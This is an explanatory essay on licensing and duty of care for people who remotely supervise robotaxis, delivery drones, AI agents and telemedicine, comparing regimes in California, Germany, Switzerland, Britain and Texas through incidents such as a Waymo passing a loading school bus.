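# Licensing and duty of care for people who remotely supervise autonomous systems

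## What remote supervisors do and how the law holds people to account

A remote supervisor is a person who watches, advises or controls an autonomous system from somewhere else. Operators of driverless taxis and delivery drones employ remote supervisors. People also supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps and limited human input. Doctors who treat patients by video are in a related position because they, too, are absent from the place where a mistake would cause harm. Lawmakers have responded to this absence by licensing the individual, licensing the company, restricting how either may work, or leaving the courts to assign blame after an accident. Most legal systems combine these approaches in ways that vary by field.

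### Three people at a distance

On the morning of 12 January 2026 a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty robotaxi run by Waymo, the driverless-car company, was coming the other way and stopped too. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from America's National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

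The drone company Wing puts its remote supervisors in an office. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes pilots in Palo Alto, California, who may be handling flights in Virginia or Texas. They have no joystick and no live camera feed. The software plans each route and the aircraft flies it. The pilot monitors the weather, other air traffic and the health of the whole system, and responds to alerts. If a drone needs to be moved by hand, a local ground worker goes out to it.

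The medical case is older and went to court. In August 2006, a psychiatrist running a telepsychiatry study evaluated a fourteen-year-old girl in a single ninety-minute video session. He sent her care team a diagnostic impression and treatment recommendations, stated in writing that he would provide no follow-up, and had no further contact. She died by suicide the following June. Her parents sued the psychiatrist's employer, among others, and the trial judge dismissed that claim, ruling that the contact had been too slight to create a duty to her. The Vermont Supreme Court reversed that decision in *White v. Harris* (2011).

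The psychiatrist questioned the patient and formed the diagnosis himself, over a video link that only carried his voice and picture. Similarly, the neurologists in Mayo Clinic's *Telestroke* examine stroke patients, take their histories and help to choose the treatment by video. Telemedicine clinicians usually perform the task themselves, though there are exceptions, such as a nurse who watches readings from a patient's home monitor. The Waymo assistant and the Wing pilot oversee a machine that performs the task. A medical licence therefore certifies the skill that the doctor uses, while a remote assistant's driving licence certifies a different skill from the job's, which is to judge a scene on a screen and answer a question about it. A supervisor's mistake also does harm only through a machine, which might not have followed the advice or might have gone wrong anyway.

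### Four grades of involvement

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people supervise partly automated underwater vehicles, set out a ten-level scale for grading how work is divided between people and machines. Many later scales derive from it. Four levels are enough to compare the legal regimes.

Under continuous control, a person operates the machine in real time. *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving*, a project record from the US Transportation Research Board, calls this "remote driving", meaning that someone outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates. It distinguishes this from remote assistance, which is strategic advice to a vehicle in a situation it cannot manage. California's regulations also define the two roles separately. When a person approves single actions, the machine proposes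 a step and waits for approval. When a person advises on request, the machine sends a question and then determines how to use the answer. A person who monitors with power to stop lets the machine work but can halt or redirect it.

Wing's pilots are monitors, as are those at Zipline, another drone delivery company. Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* explains that remote pilots can override a flight path if bad weather or another aircraft gets in the way. The psychiatrist falls outside the scale because he had no machine to supervise, although his role looks much like advising on request, since the girl's care team was free to reject his recommendations.

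Remote work on robotaxis is harder to classify. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) classes it as advice, on the grounds that assistants answer requests rather than watch vehicles continuously, and the driving system can use or reject their answers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Koopman argues instead that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He says a Waymo could be described as dropping for some tens of seconds to Level 2, a partly automated mode in which a human must supervise the driving throughout. The Austin incident gives him some support. The stopped car sent a yes-or-no question and moved off after receiving the wrong answer, so answering was in practice very close to approving a single action.

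In other cases, remote assistants seem to have too little control. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it clear, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, has raised the possibility that robotaxis in a power cut could receive advice and reject all of it. The same worker may also do several jobs within minutes. The NTSB found that after a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. A rule based on the job title "assistant" may therefore not cover everything the assistant does.

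The grade also affects what a staffing figure means. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43. Zipline (2026) lists an approval for one remote pilot per 100 aircraft. These ratios can't be compared directly as measures of workload, because the pilot is responsible for all 100 aircraft at once, while a Waymo assistant deals with one car's question at a time.

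*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an AI agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The consultant gives feedback and preferences when the agent seeks them. The approver hears from the agent only when it hits a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential step that needs a signature. The observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, because a developer can make a very capable agent check in before every step. I expect courts to care about that point, whatever kind of machine is involved.

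 The company that chooses the grade also chooses how much its supervisor could have prevented.

### The legal tools

Some legal tools, including licences, apply before anyone is hurt. A personal licence permits a named individual to do a task, and the authority that grants it can suspend or withdraw it. An operator licence permits a company to run a service and places duties on the company. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, issues both kinds for drones. Personal licensing can grow quickly. CASA counted about 16,500 remote pilot licences in mid-2020, up from fewer than 3,300 four years earlier.

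Employer certification is weaker. It is the company's own record that a worker has trained for a particular task and passed its tests. Waymo, for example, describes its Event Response Team as "certified" to deal with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. The training may be excellent, but the company sets the standard, and a worker who loses the certificate can still take the same job at a competitor.

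Professional discipline requires a governing body. A medical board, for example, can reprimand a doctor or restrict or end the doctor's practice for poor conduct, even if it injured nobody. No comparable body governs remote assistants.

Regulators often combine these tools in one document. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), which the US Federal Aviation Administration granted to Wing, lets one pilot oversee up to 100 drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning out of range of the pilot's unaided eyes. The permission belongs to the company, and the agency can cancel it at any time. It also makes one named "Responsible Person" answerable to the agency for safety, and that person must keep a list of the pilots with their certificate numbers, as well as records of their training. (The waiver does not cover carrying other people's goods for pay on BVLOS flights, so Wing needs a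 different permission for that.)

The remaining tools come into play afterwards. Negligence is the usual basis for a claim by an injured person, who has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell short of the standard of care, the level of skill and attention against which a court judges the conduct.
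- **Causation:** the breach led to the harm, and closely enough for the law to count it.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises.

In *White v. Harris*, the Vermont Supreme Court held that one consultation had created a limited doctor-patient relationship, and that ending the contact did not end the clinician's responsibility for the quality of the advice already given. The court decided only that a duty existed, leaving the standard of care, breach and causation for later proceedings with expert evidence. The case suggests that brief, remote and purely advisory contact can create a duty of care. But it does not apply neatly to a remote assistant, who has no relationship with the children beside a bus. The Austin incident could not support a negligence claim for injury, however careless the answer, because nobody was injured.

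In the English case *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court distinguished making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit, and upheld the general rule that there is no duty of care to protect a person from injury. An assistant who tells a stationary car to go has made matters worse, but a monitor who never presses stop has, on one reading, only failed to help. The rule has exceptions, including for people who have assumed responsibility for someone's safety, but watching someone does not automatically mean assuming that responsibility. Kennedys' *The duty of care owed by public authorities* cites a case in which social workers had investigated and monitored a family without doing so. A company's own monitor is in a different position from a social worker, because the company created the danger. A driver who fails to brake is still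 driving badly, and a court could well view a drone company's failure to stop its drone in the same way.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. According to *Supreme Court rules again on boundaries of vicarious liability*, by the law firm CMS, English courts ask whether the relationship is employment or akin to it, and whether the wrongful act is closely enough connected with what the worker had authority to do. The law firm TLT notes that the doctrine does not cover true independent contractors, so a company that contracts out its remote supervision may not be vicariously liable for the supervisors' wrongs.

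Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The claimant must show that the activity or product caused the harm and that the law places that risk on the defendant. For products, this usually means proving a defect. In criminal cases, the state prosecutes the accused, the standard of proof is higher, and the court imposes penalties instead of compensation. Criminal liability also depends on the wording of the offence. The Texas school-bus offence applies to drivers who fail to stop, and according to Waymo, the person in Michigan who answered "No" was not driving.

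### One accident, eight tools

The invented collision discussed here is based on a real one. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that a ground crew had scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58 that morning, and that the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. Nobody was hurt.

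Suppose a different company has one supervisor watching forty drones. She is an employee, holds a remote pilot licence and has passed the company's tests. A drone hits a crane and an alert appears on her screen. Under the company's manual, she must close the route at once, but she is busy with another alert and does not. Three minutes later a second drone hits the crane, and the wreckage injures a worker below.

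| Tool | Who would answer | What it turns on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal licence | The supervisor, to the regulator | Whether she broke the licence's conditions |
| Operator licence | The company, to the regulator | Whether its staffing, alerts and obstacle checks met the terms of its permission |
| Employer certification | The supervisor, to her employer | The company's own rules; it can retrain or dismiss her |
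| Professional discipline | Probably nobody | Whether her occupation has a disciplinary body |
| Negligence | The supervisor; also the company, for its own carelessness | Duty, breach, causation and damage |
| Vicarious liability | The company, for the supervisor's negligence | Her employment, and the link between her job and the mistake |
| Strict liability | The company or the manufacturer | Whether the law puts this risk on them, or the product had a defect |
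| Criminal liability | The supervisor, the company, both or neither | Whether their conduct fits an offence |

Most of the argument would be about negligence. The supervisor would say that a reasonable person with forty drones and two alerts could have done no better. If a court agreed, she would not have breached her duty, and the company could not be vicariously liable for her conduct. The injured worker would then argue that the company itself was negligent, for example in assigning the supervisor forty drones or relying on a scan from before the crane went up. Causation is also uncertain, because closing the route would have made no difference if the second drone needed four minutes to change course.

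Small changes to the facts could change who is liable. If the second drone had prompted her to confirm that the route was clear, and she had done so, the case would no longer raise the difficulty about failing to help. If she had worked for an outside contractor, the contractor would normally be vicariously liable instead of the drone company, and the worker might need to prove that the company itself was careless.

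### Four questions to ask of any regime

The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM, 2024) describes rules that separate the operator who carries out remote interventions from the supervisor who checks that the operator follows the procedures. A law that covers only one of these roles leaves the employer to set the rules for the other.

The work may be open to anyone the company chooses, to anyone who passes the company's checks, or only to people with an official licence. Waymo requires its assistants to hold driving licences and gives them criminal-record checks, drug tests and colour-vision tests. The FAA's waiver relies on pilots the agency has certified.

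The conditions for remote supervision cover the number of machines per person, working hours, the quality of the connection and the supervisor's location. Wing's waiver, for instance, caps the number of drones and requires the pilot to be in the continental United States.

The law can specify that the supervisor, the company, the manufacturer or some combination of them is liable for harm. If it names no one, the injured person has to find out who was on duty, who employed that person and whose carelessness caused the harm, mostly from records that the company holds.

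## Personal qualifications for remote drivers and remote assistants: California, Germany and Switzerland

California and Germany both set qualifications for people who work remotely with driverless vehicles, but they differ on which job needs the better-qualified person. California requires more of someone who drives a vehicle remotely than of someone who advises one, because it treats remote work as a form of driving that needs less scrutiny the less directly the worker controls the vehicle. Germany requires an engineering or technician's qualification from the person who supervises a driverless vehicle, but not from a remote driver, because its lawmakers saw supervision as an engineer's job.

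### California: driving or advising

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the approval of the current rules on 28 April 2026 in a press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect at once, and the department set later dates for others. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists three rounds of public comment on the drafts between April 2025 and February 2026.

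The rules depend on how remote drivers and remote assistants are defined. Section 227.02 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* separates them by the "dynamic driving task" (the moment-to-moment work of driving). A remote driver performs all or part of that task in real time, or takes it over after a failure. A remote assistant informs or advises the vehicle without driving it, and can also give it new goals or tasks or alert it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state).

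The boundary between remote assistance and remote driving is not entirely clear, because the dynamic driving task covers more than operating the controls. Under Section 227.02, it also includes planning manoeuvres and recognising and classifying objects and events, but excludes strategic choices such as picking a destination or a waypoint. An assistant who sends a car down another street is therefore clearly advising. But an assistant who tells a car what is in front of it, as the one in Michigan did with the Austin school bus, has classified an object. On a literal reading, that person has performed part of the driving task and would need a remote driver's permit.

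The DMV is very unlikely to have meant this, because very little would then count as information and advice. But when a car starts moving based on what the assistant says, as one did in Austin, the literal reading is nearly right.

In California, remote drivers need a personal licence, the Remote Driver Permit, under section 227.38. The manufacturer, which can be a company that fits its driving system to another maker's cars, must give the DMV the driver's name and driving licence number. The driver must have held a valid licence for three years and have no more than one violation point for traffic offences. A conviction in the past ten years for driving under the influence of drink or drugs disqualifies an applicant, as does a licence suspension for the same reason. Having been the driver at fault in an accident that injured or killed someone also disqualifies an applicant, but this condition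 applies "at that time", which leaves it unclear how many years back it reaches. The driver must also be enrolled in a state scheme that alerts employers to changes in driving records.

The same conditions apply to test drivers, who sit behind the wheel of an autonomous vehicle during trials. According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, the DMV reasoned that a remote driver is "akin to a test driver". The two are alike in responsibility but less so in the skill they need, because a test driver can feel the car brake, sees the street directly and has no delay on the controls. California has no state exam in driving through a screen. Instead, the manufacturer must train and certify each remote driver for every task it assigns. The rules go further only for heavy trucks, whose remote drivers must also meet federal standards on commercial driving skills, working hours, and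 drug and alcohol testing.

Section 227.40 sets much lighter requirements for remote assistants. An assistant must hold a valid driving licence, work for the manufacturer as an employee, contractor or designee, and have the manufacturer's certificate for each type of request they receive. Assistants need no state permit or minimum period of driving experience, and the section sets no limit on violation points. A past drink-driving conviction does not disqualify an assistant whose licence is valid again. The manufacturer keeps a list of its assistants with their licence numbers, but section 227.40 does not require it to identify them to the DMV when it applies for a permit, whereas it must identify its drivers. SFMTA had told the DMV that it supported individual permits for assistants as well as drivers, but the adopted rules require them only for drivers.

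This leaves employer certification as nearly the only check on an assistant's competence. An assistant first completes basic training and tests on the driving system, the software tools and the procedure for escalating a problem, and then further training for a particular type of request. For example, a company could certify someone to deal with a blocked lane and later with a police roadblock. This training is more relevant to the job than a driving record is. But the rules do not list the types of request or set a pass mark, so a company could define one very broad type, such as "unclear scene ahead", and certify everyone for it after a short course. The manufacturer must send the DMV a new course outline whenever it makes a material change, but the outline does not show how hard the test is.

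Remote drivers and remote assistants must both be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop in its path and follow the instructions of emergency services. The manufacturer must immediately remove anyone who ceases to qualify. It must also describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue among remote drivers. Section 227.40 has no equivalent requirement for assistants, although the manufacturer must explain how it decides how many assistants need to be available. The rules also class dispatchers and customer-support staff as "remote operations support", but these staff need no personal qualification unless they also work as remote drivers or assistants.

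Sections 227.38 and 227.40 appear in the rules for testing, but they also cover commercial services. The California DMV's companion *Order to Adopt* for deployment applies them to any manufacturer that provides remote support to vehicles in ordinary service.

### Germany: an engineer in charge

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV), an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022), has governed driverless vehicles in Germany since July 2022. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, whom the Road Traffic Act defines as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not normally steer.

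Under section 14 of the AFGBV, the supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's training on the vehicle and hold a driving licence of the matching class. Finally, the authorities have to be satisfied that the person is reliable, which they judge from a criminal-record certificate and two driving registers. Anyone with more than three penalty points fails this test. (German drivers lose their licence at eight.)

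The technical supervisor's duties after a vehicle stops help explain why the role calls for an engineer. If the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before letting the vehicle continue, and must record the result. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over driving manually until the defect is fixed. If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, it must be removed from the road immediately and the stop investigated afterwards using the stored driving data.

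Suppose a driverless bus stops because one sensor reports an obstacle that does not appear on camera. In California, an assistant could report that the road looks clear, and the bus would start moving again if its software accepted that report. In Germany, the supervisor would have to find out whether the sensor was faulty, dirty or correct.

The engineer does not have to do all of this in person. With the consent of the vehicle's keeper (the *Halter*, the person or company that runs it), the engineer can use helpers with at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. Helpers do not need a degree, so a former bus driver could do the job. They must have training from the manufacturer at least once a year, ending in a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Those who approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually also need a licence of the matching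 class.

The state vets each technical supervisor but does not issue a personal licence. The keeper submits the supervisor's certificates when applying for approval of the area where the vehicle will run, and must report any change of supervisor at once. If the supervisor no longer meets the conditions, the authority has to revoke the keeper's approval to operate there.

### Germany: the remote driver

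Remote driving in Germany has had separate rules since 1 December 2025. Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) covers passenger and goods vehicles that a person outside the vehicle steers by technical means. Section 3 makes that person the vehicle's legal driver while he or she is controlling it or is supposed to be. The duties that traffic law places on drivers therefore apply to remote drivers too, without a new legal category. Both the driver and the control equipment must be located in Germany.

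Section 10 requires the remote driver to be at least 21, to have held a European Union, European Economic Area or Swiss licence for the relevant class of vehicle for three years without a break, and to be an employee of the keeper, whereas California accepts contractors. The driver must meet the medical standard for people who carry passengers, must not be deaf or severely hard of hearing in either ear, and must be able to make out the relevant information on the control station's screen. A candidate with more than three penalty points is ineligible, as is also the case for the technical supervisor.

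The keeper must also train the driver in at least eleven subjects. Four would be familiar to any professional driver: the safety of other road users, the safety and comfort of passengers, driving in different traffic and weather, and checks on the vehicle before, during and after a trip. Three concern the workplace: the law and procedures of remote operation (including how to take over control and hand it back), the control station, and communication with colleagues, passengers and police. The other four, which arise because the driver is not in the vehicle, are delay in the connection, faults in the video link, the effects of workload on awareness and safety, and the experience of a virtual scene, which includes cybersickness (nausea caused by a moving picture).

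Delay shows why an ordinary driving test is not enough. The ordinance limits the combined delay of the picture and the control signal to 0.2 seconds unless the keeper takes extra precautions. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.78 metres in that time, without the remote driver being able to influence it. If the delay increases, the control station must calculate a lower speed at which the vehicle would cover the same distance:

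adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ actual delay in seconds

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a remote driver travelling at 50 km/h has to slow to 40 km/h. The station displays the lower speed and warns the driver, who must then slow down safely in the surrounding traffic. Even someone with thirty years of driving experience may never have had to make this kind of adjustment.

Under sections 11 to 14, a remote driver may control only one vehicle at a time, must observe the normal rules on driving and rest periods, and may not carry dangerous goods. The keeper must check the driver's competence regularly, for instance by accompanying trips, recording them or using a simulator, and must provide further training when the technology or the operation changes. Drivers must tell the keeper at once if they exceed three points or lose their licence. The authorities can also ban a person from remote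 driving, and the keeper may not then use that person as a remote driver.

The German ordinance expires on 30 November 2030. Each vehicle keeper must arrange an independent research project on how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers themselves, and on whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so none is due before the end of 2028. Until then, the eleven subjects and the age limit are the ministry's best guess. California's sections 227.38 and 227.40 require no such study.

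| Requirement | California: remote driver | California: remote assistant | Germany: remote driver | Germany: technical supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official check on the person | State permit | None | Keeper sends the authority a name and proof of training | Keeper sends the authority record certificates |
| Driving licence | Held for three years | Valid | Held for three years | Valid |
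| Penalty points (scales differ) | At most one | No limit | At most three | At most three |
| Education | None | None | None | Engineering degree or technician's certificate |
| Who provides the training | Manufacturer, for each task | Manufacturer, for each type of request | Keeper, in eleven subjects | Manufacturer |
| Medical standard | None for cars | None | As for carrying passengers | None |

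Very different people qualify under these rules. A taxi driver with a clean record over thirty years could do either job in California after the company's training. In Germany, the same person could become a remote driver if fit enough, but could only be a helper to a technical supervisor. A 23-year-old engineering graduate who passed the driving test last year could become a technical supervisor, because section 14 sets no minimum period for holding a licence, but would have to wait two years to drive remotely in California or Germany.

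### The objection to the degree

Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, wants to change section 14. In its February 2026 position paper, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, it argues that a general academic degree does not prove that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. It says that requiring a degree keeps capable people out and burdens companies without measurably improving safety.

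Bitkom represents companies that would have to pay the engineers, and its paper has no figures on staffing or safety. Bitkom also overstates the burden when it complains that the rule prescribes formal qualifications for supporting tasks, since helpers need experience and training instead of a degree. Its main objection is still hard to answer, because a degree in aerospace engineering may be decades old and have nothing to do with driving software, and the manufacturer has to train its holder from the beginning anyway. The best argument for the requirement is that someone investigating a stop needs to understand how sensors and control systems fail. That would justify having an engineer available to the control centre, but it is a weaker reason for putting an engineer in charge of every vehicle.

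The association also wants the law to allow a company to be the technical supervisor, with employees carrying out its duties, and cites Britain's planned operator of vehicles with no user in charge as a model. This would suit a fleet that runs day and night, with different staff on each shift. The change is separate from the degree requirement, since lawmakers could drop the degree and keep a named individual, or make a company the supervisor and require it to employ engineers. If they allowed a company without keeping any conditions for its staff, the authorities would no longer see the record of the individual who approves a manoeuvre and would have to rely on the employer's certification, much as California does for remote assistants.

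The legislature amended the AFGBV on 12 May 2026, three months after Bitkom's paper. Section 14 still requires a natural person with an engineering or technician's qualification.

Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving, in force since March 2025, allows driverless vehicles on officially approved routes if an operator in a control centre monitors them. The Swiss operator's job is therefore more like the German technical supervisor's than that of a California assistant, who may do nothing until a vehicle sends a request.

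### Whether advice merits a lighter credential

California has good reasons for its choice. A driving record shows how someone has behaved at the wheel over several years, including whether they speed or drink before driving. A remote driver faces many of the same choices, but an assistant does not choose a speed or a following distance, so a clean record is weaker evidence that an assistant is fit for the job. Requiring the driver's permit for every assistant would exclude some people who are very good at reading a scene but have two speeding offences, and it would admit careful drivers who are bad at reading one.

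But more control does not always mean more potential for harm. A remote driver who moves a stalled car to the kerb at walking pace has full control but can do little damage, while an assistant who never drives can send a car past a loading school bus with a one-word answer. The lighter credential for assistants is safe only where the vehicle can detect a wrong answer. The car's sensors can still detect a parked lorry if an assistant wrongly reports that the lane is clear. But if the assistant wrongly reports that a bus's signals are off, the car may have no better information, since it presumably sent the question because it was uncertain about the signals.

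Questions about traffic law are therefore the weak point, and the licence requirement only partly addresses them. A licence shows that its holder once passed a test on the rules of the road, but section 227.40 does not specify which state or country must have issued it. Someone licensed abroad may never have been tested on stopping for an oncoming school bus, which most countries outside North America do not require.

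An engineering degree would not fill this gap, because it helps someone diagnose a faulty sensor but not interpret a school bus's stop arm. Germany in effect accepts this by allowing helpers without degrees to approve manoeuvres. Its annual retraining, which ends with a practical test, is more relevant, whereas California sets no retraining interval for assistants. But the German test comes from the manufacturer, and a robotaxi company may be both manufacturer and keeper.

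The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two jobs. Under section 227.38, a remote driver must have no more than one violation point to remain eligible. Assistants have no equivalent limit, however many violations follow from their answers, and no state permit on which their mistakes could be recorded. When a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, the police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

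The lack of a fatigue rule for remote assistants is the hardest part of section 227.40 to defend. Tired people miss things on a screen whether they are steering or answering questions, and California has already accepted that remote drivers need such a rule.

It would make more sense to base the credential on how the vehicle uses the assistant's answer. If the software can check the advice against its own sensors, employer certification is probably enough. If the vehicle will proceed on a yes or no alone, the assistant is deciding a question of traffic law and should have to pass a test set by someone other than the employer. California could do this without abandoning section 227.40, which already ties certification to types of request. The DMV would need to name the riskiest types, such as those involving school buses and police directions, and set a minimum test for each. The state should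 test road scenes and traffic law, which change slowly, and let each company train assistants on its own software. This would address the objection companies would raise, that their software changes faster than any state test could.

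## Licensing the company that runs driverless vehicles: Britain, Texas and Japan

Britain, Texas and Japan give permission to the organisation that runs a driverless service and leave it to find and train its own remote staff. They differ in how much they ask about those staff before giving permission. Texas asks nothing, while Japan examines the company's training plan and places legal duties on a designated supervisor. Britain's Act would allow either approach, and the government has not chosen one. Bitkom recommended Britain's planned operator to Germany as a model.

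### Britain: one operator for the whole journey

Part 1, Chapter 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the Secretary of State to create a licence for "no-user-in-charge operators". A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who can take control of it. The Act largely protects this person from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. When a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is to oversee it.

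Section 12 covers any journey by a vehicle with an authorised no-user-in-charge feature if, at some point, that feature is engaged or nobody in the vehicle is controlling it. If a lorry drives itself along a motorway and a remote driver then takes it through smaller roads to a depot, the operator has the same general responsibility for both parts of the journey.

If the minister makes regulations, they must be designed to ensure, as far as the minister thinks reasonably practicable, that the operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, is of good repute and in good financial standing, and is competent to do what the regulations require. The chapter doesn't mention remote staff. An operator with untrained assistants would presumably fail the competence test, but the Act doesn't indicate what training would be enough.

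Section 13 also leaves the grounds for suspending or withdrawing a licence to the regulations, along with fees, renewals and appeals. It allows the regulations to give functions to the traffic commissioners, who already license lorry and bus companies. The regulations can also require an operator to comply with the conditions in its licence.

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, describes the penalties in more detail. A regulator could issue compliance notices, order redress or impose fines, and could vary, suspend or withdraw a licence. An operator that misled regulators about safety, or ignored a statutory notice, could be prosecuted. To assess good repute, the department suggests asking whether an applicant has misled regulators anywhere in the world, so a robotaxi company's record in America would count.

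The department's questions about staff are much more open. It asks what training, health checks, qualifications and vetting remote assistants should have, "if any". It also asks whether to regulate their working hours and what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support. But it assumes that assistance tasks "should not be safety critical", because the driving system makes the final decision. The Austin school bus incident is a good reason to doubt that assumption, since the car moved off after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

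The department has largely decided that remote drivers will need a driving licence for the vehicle they control, and probably health and background checks. It has also largely decided that an operator that contracts out its remote operations will keep ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility for the journey. The operator's licence could therefore still be at risk if a contractor fails, even though hiring the contractor may protect the operator from vicarious liability.

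No company can yet apply for an operator licence. Chapter 2 was not in force when the Act became law, and the call for evidence ran until 5 March 2026. The government planned to introduce the Act's separate permits for passenger services that spring, before operator licensing. In June it published *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The consultation ended on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Simmons & Simmons reports in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* that regulations on how companies may market automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027. Neither the consultation nor the regulations deal with who may run a service. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reports that a further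 consultation is due in the second half of 2026, once the government has drafted the wider framework.

### Why the Law Commissions chose the company

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that propose changes to the law, proposed the operator licence in a joint report in January 2022. The English and Welsh commission then advised the government separately on remote driving. Its summary of that advice, *Remote Driving* (2023), gives the fuller argument for licensing organisations.

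The commission found that British law did not require a driver to be in the vehicle and did not clearly stop a "risk-tolerant organisation" from opening a remote driving centre. If something went wrong, the driver was the main person accountable, even when the organisation had caused the problem. The commission thought the organisation should be mainly accountable instead, because it controls many of the things safety depends on.

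Its list of what a company should cover in a safety case (the document arguing that an operation is safe enough) has ten items. Three concern the staff: their training, their health and vetting, and their attention and rest. Most of the others concern equipment and premises, such as the communication network, the workstation and the system that takes over if the connection fails. A very basic takeover system might only brake while the vehicle continued on its current path. If the lane curved to the left, the vehicle could cross the centre line and stop in front of oncoming traffic. Even a skilled remote driver could not prevent this, because the connection would already have failed.

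The commission also wanted to avoid relying on the distinction between assisting and driving. Suppose a remote worker tells a vehicle to stop. If the vehicle finds a place to pull in by itself, the commission would call that assistance. If it merely brakes in its lane, the worker has controlled its speed and is driving, even though the worker may have pressed the same button in both cases. A company licence covers both jobs, so the regulator has less need to work out which one the worker was doing. The distinction matters more under California's permit system, because only the driver must hold a permit.

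For remote driving without automation, such as delivering hire cars to customers, the commission proposed a second licence for an "Entity for Remote Driving Operation". Both this licence and the operator licence would initially last five years and allow the regulator to enter and inspect control centres. Companies that hid safety information when applying for either licence would commit an offence. The commission advised banning remote driving beyond line of sight until Parliament passed a new Act, unless the vehicle had a safety driver on board or the company had a special exemption.

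Chapter 2 of the 2024 Act creates only the first licence. That licence does not cover a company that steers ordinary hire cars from a control room, because those cars have no authorised self-driving feature.

Individual remote drivers would still have obligations. The Law Commission wanted them to have specific training on top of a driving licence. Its project page, *Remote driving*, concludes that the organisation should be responsible for matters beyond the driver's knowledge or control. A driver who looks away from the screen to read a text message would presumably still be held responsible.

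### Texas: a form without questions about staff

Texas passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025, and its Department of Motor Vehicles has enforced the resulting authorisation since 28 May 2026. Any company that carries goods or passengers commercially without a human driver must have one. The requirements appear in the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. An applicant gives its contact details and acknowledges a statement that its vehicles:

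- can obey state traffic law;
- carry a recording device;
- have a driving system that complies with federal law;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if that system fails;
- have a Texas registration and title;
- have the required insurance or self-insurance.

The company must also certify that it has given the state police agency a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. The plan will probably include how to reach the company's remote staff, but the company does not have to state in its application who those people are, what training they have or where they work. Waymo could therefore have completed the application without mentioning that the person answering questions about Austin's streets was in Michigan.

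The authorisation is free and never expires. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke it if a vehicle is not in "safe operational condition" and its operation endangers the public, meaning it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department has said it is unlikely to act in less serious cases. This test is easier to apply to a car with failing brakes than to a control room with badly trained staff. If the Austin incident happened again, the department could reasonably argue that driving past a loading school bus is likely to injure a child. It would find it harder to show that the car itself was in an unsafe condition, because a person made the immediate mistake.

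The procedure also gives a company several chances to keep operating. The department sets a deadline for correcting the problem. If the company doesn't certify that it has corrected the problem, the department issues a decision, which becomes final on the eleventh day unless the company asks for a review. The company then has ten days to request a hearing before a separate state office, and the department has ten more days to file for one. The hearing must take place within 60 days of that filing, or the company gets its authorisation back immediately.

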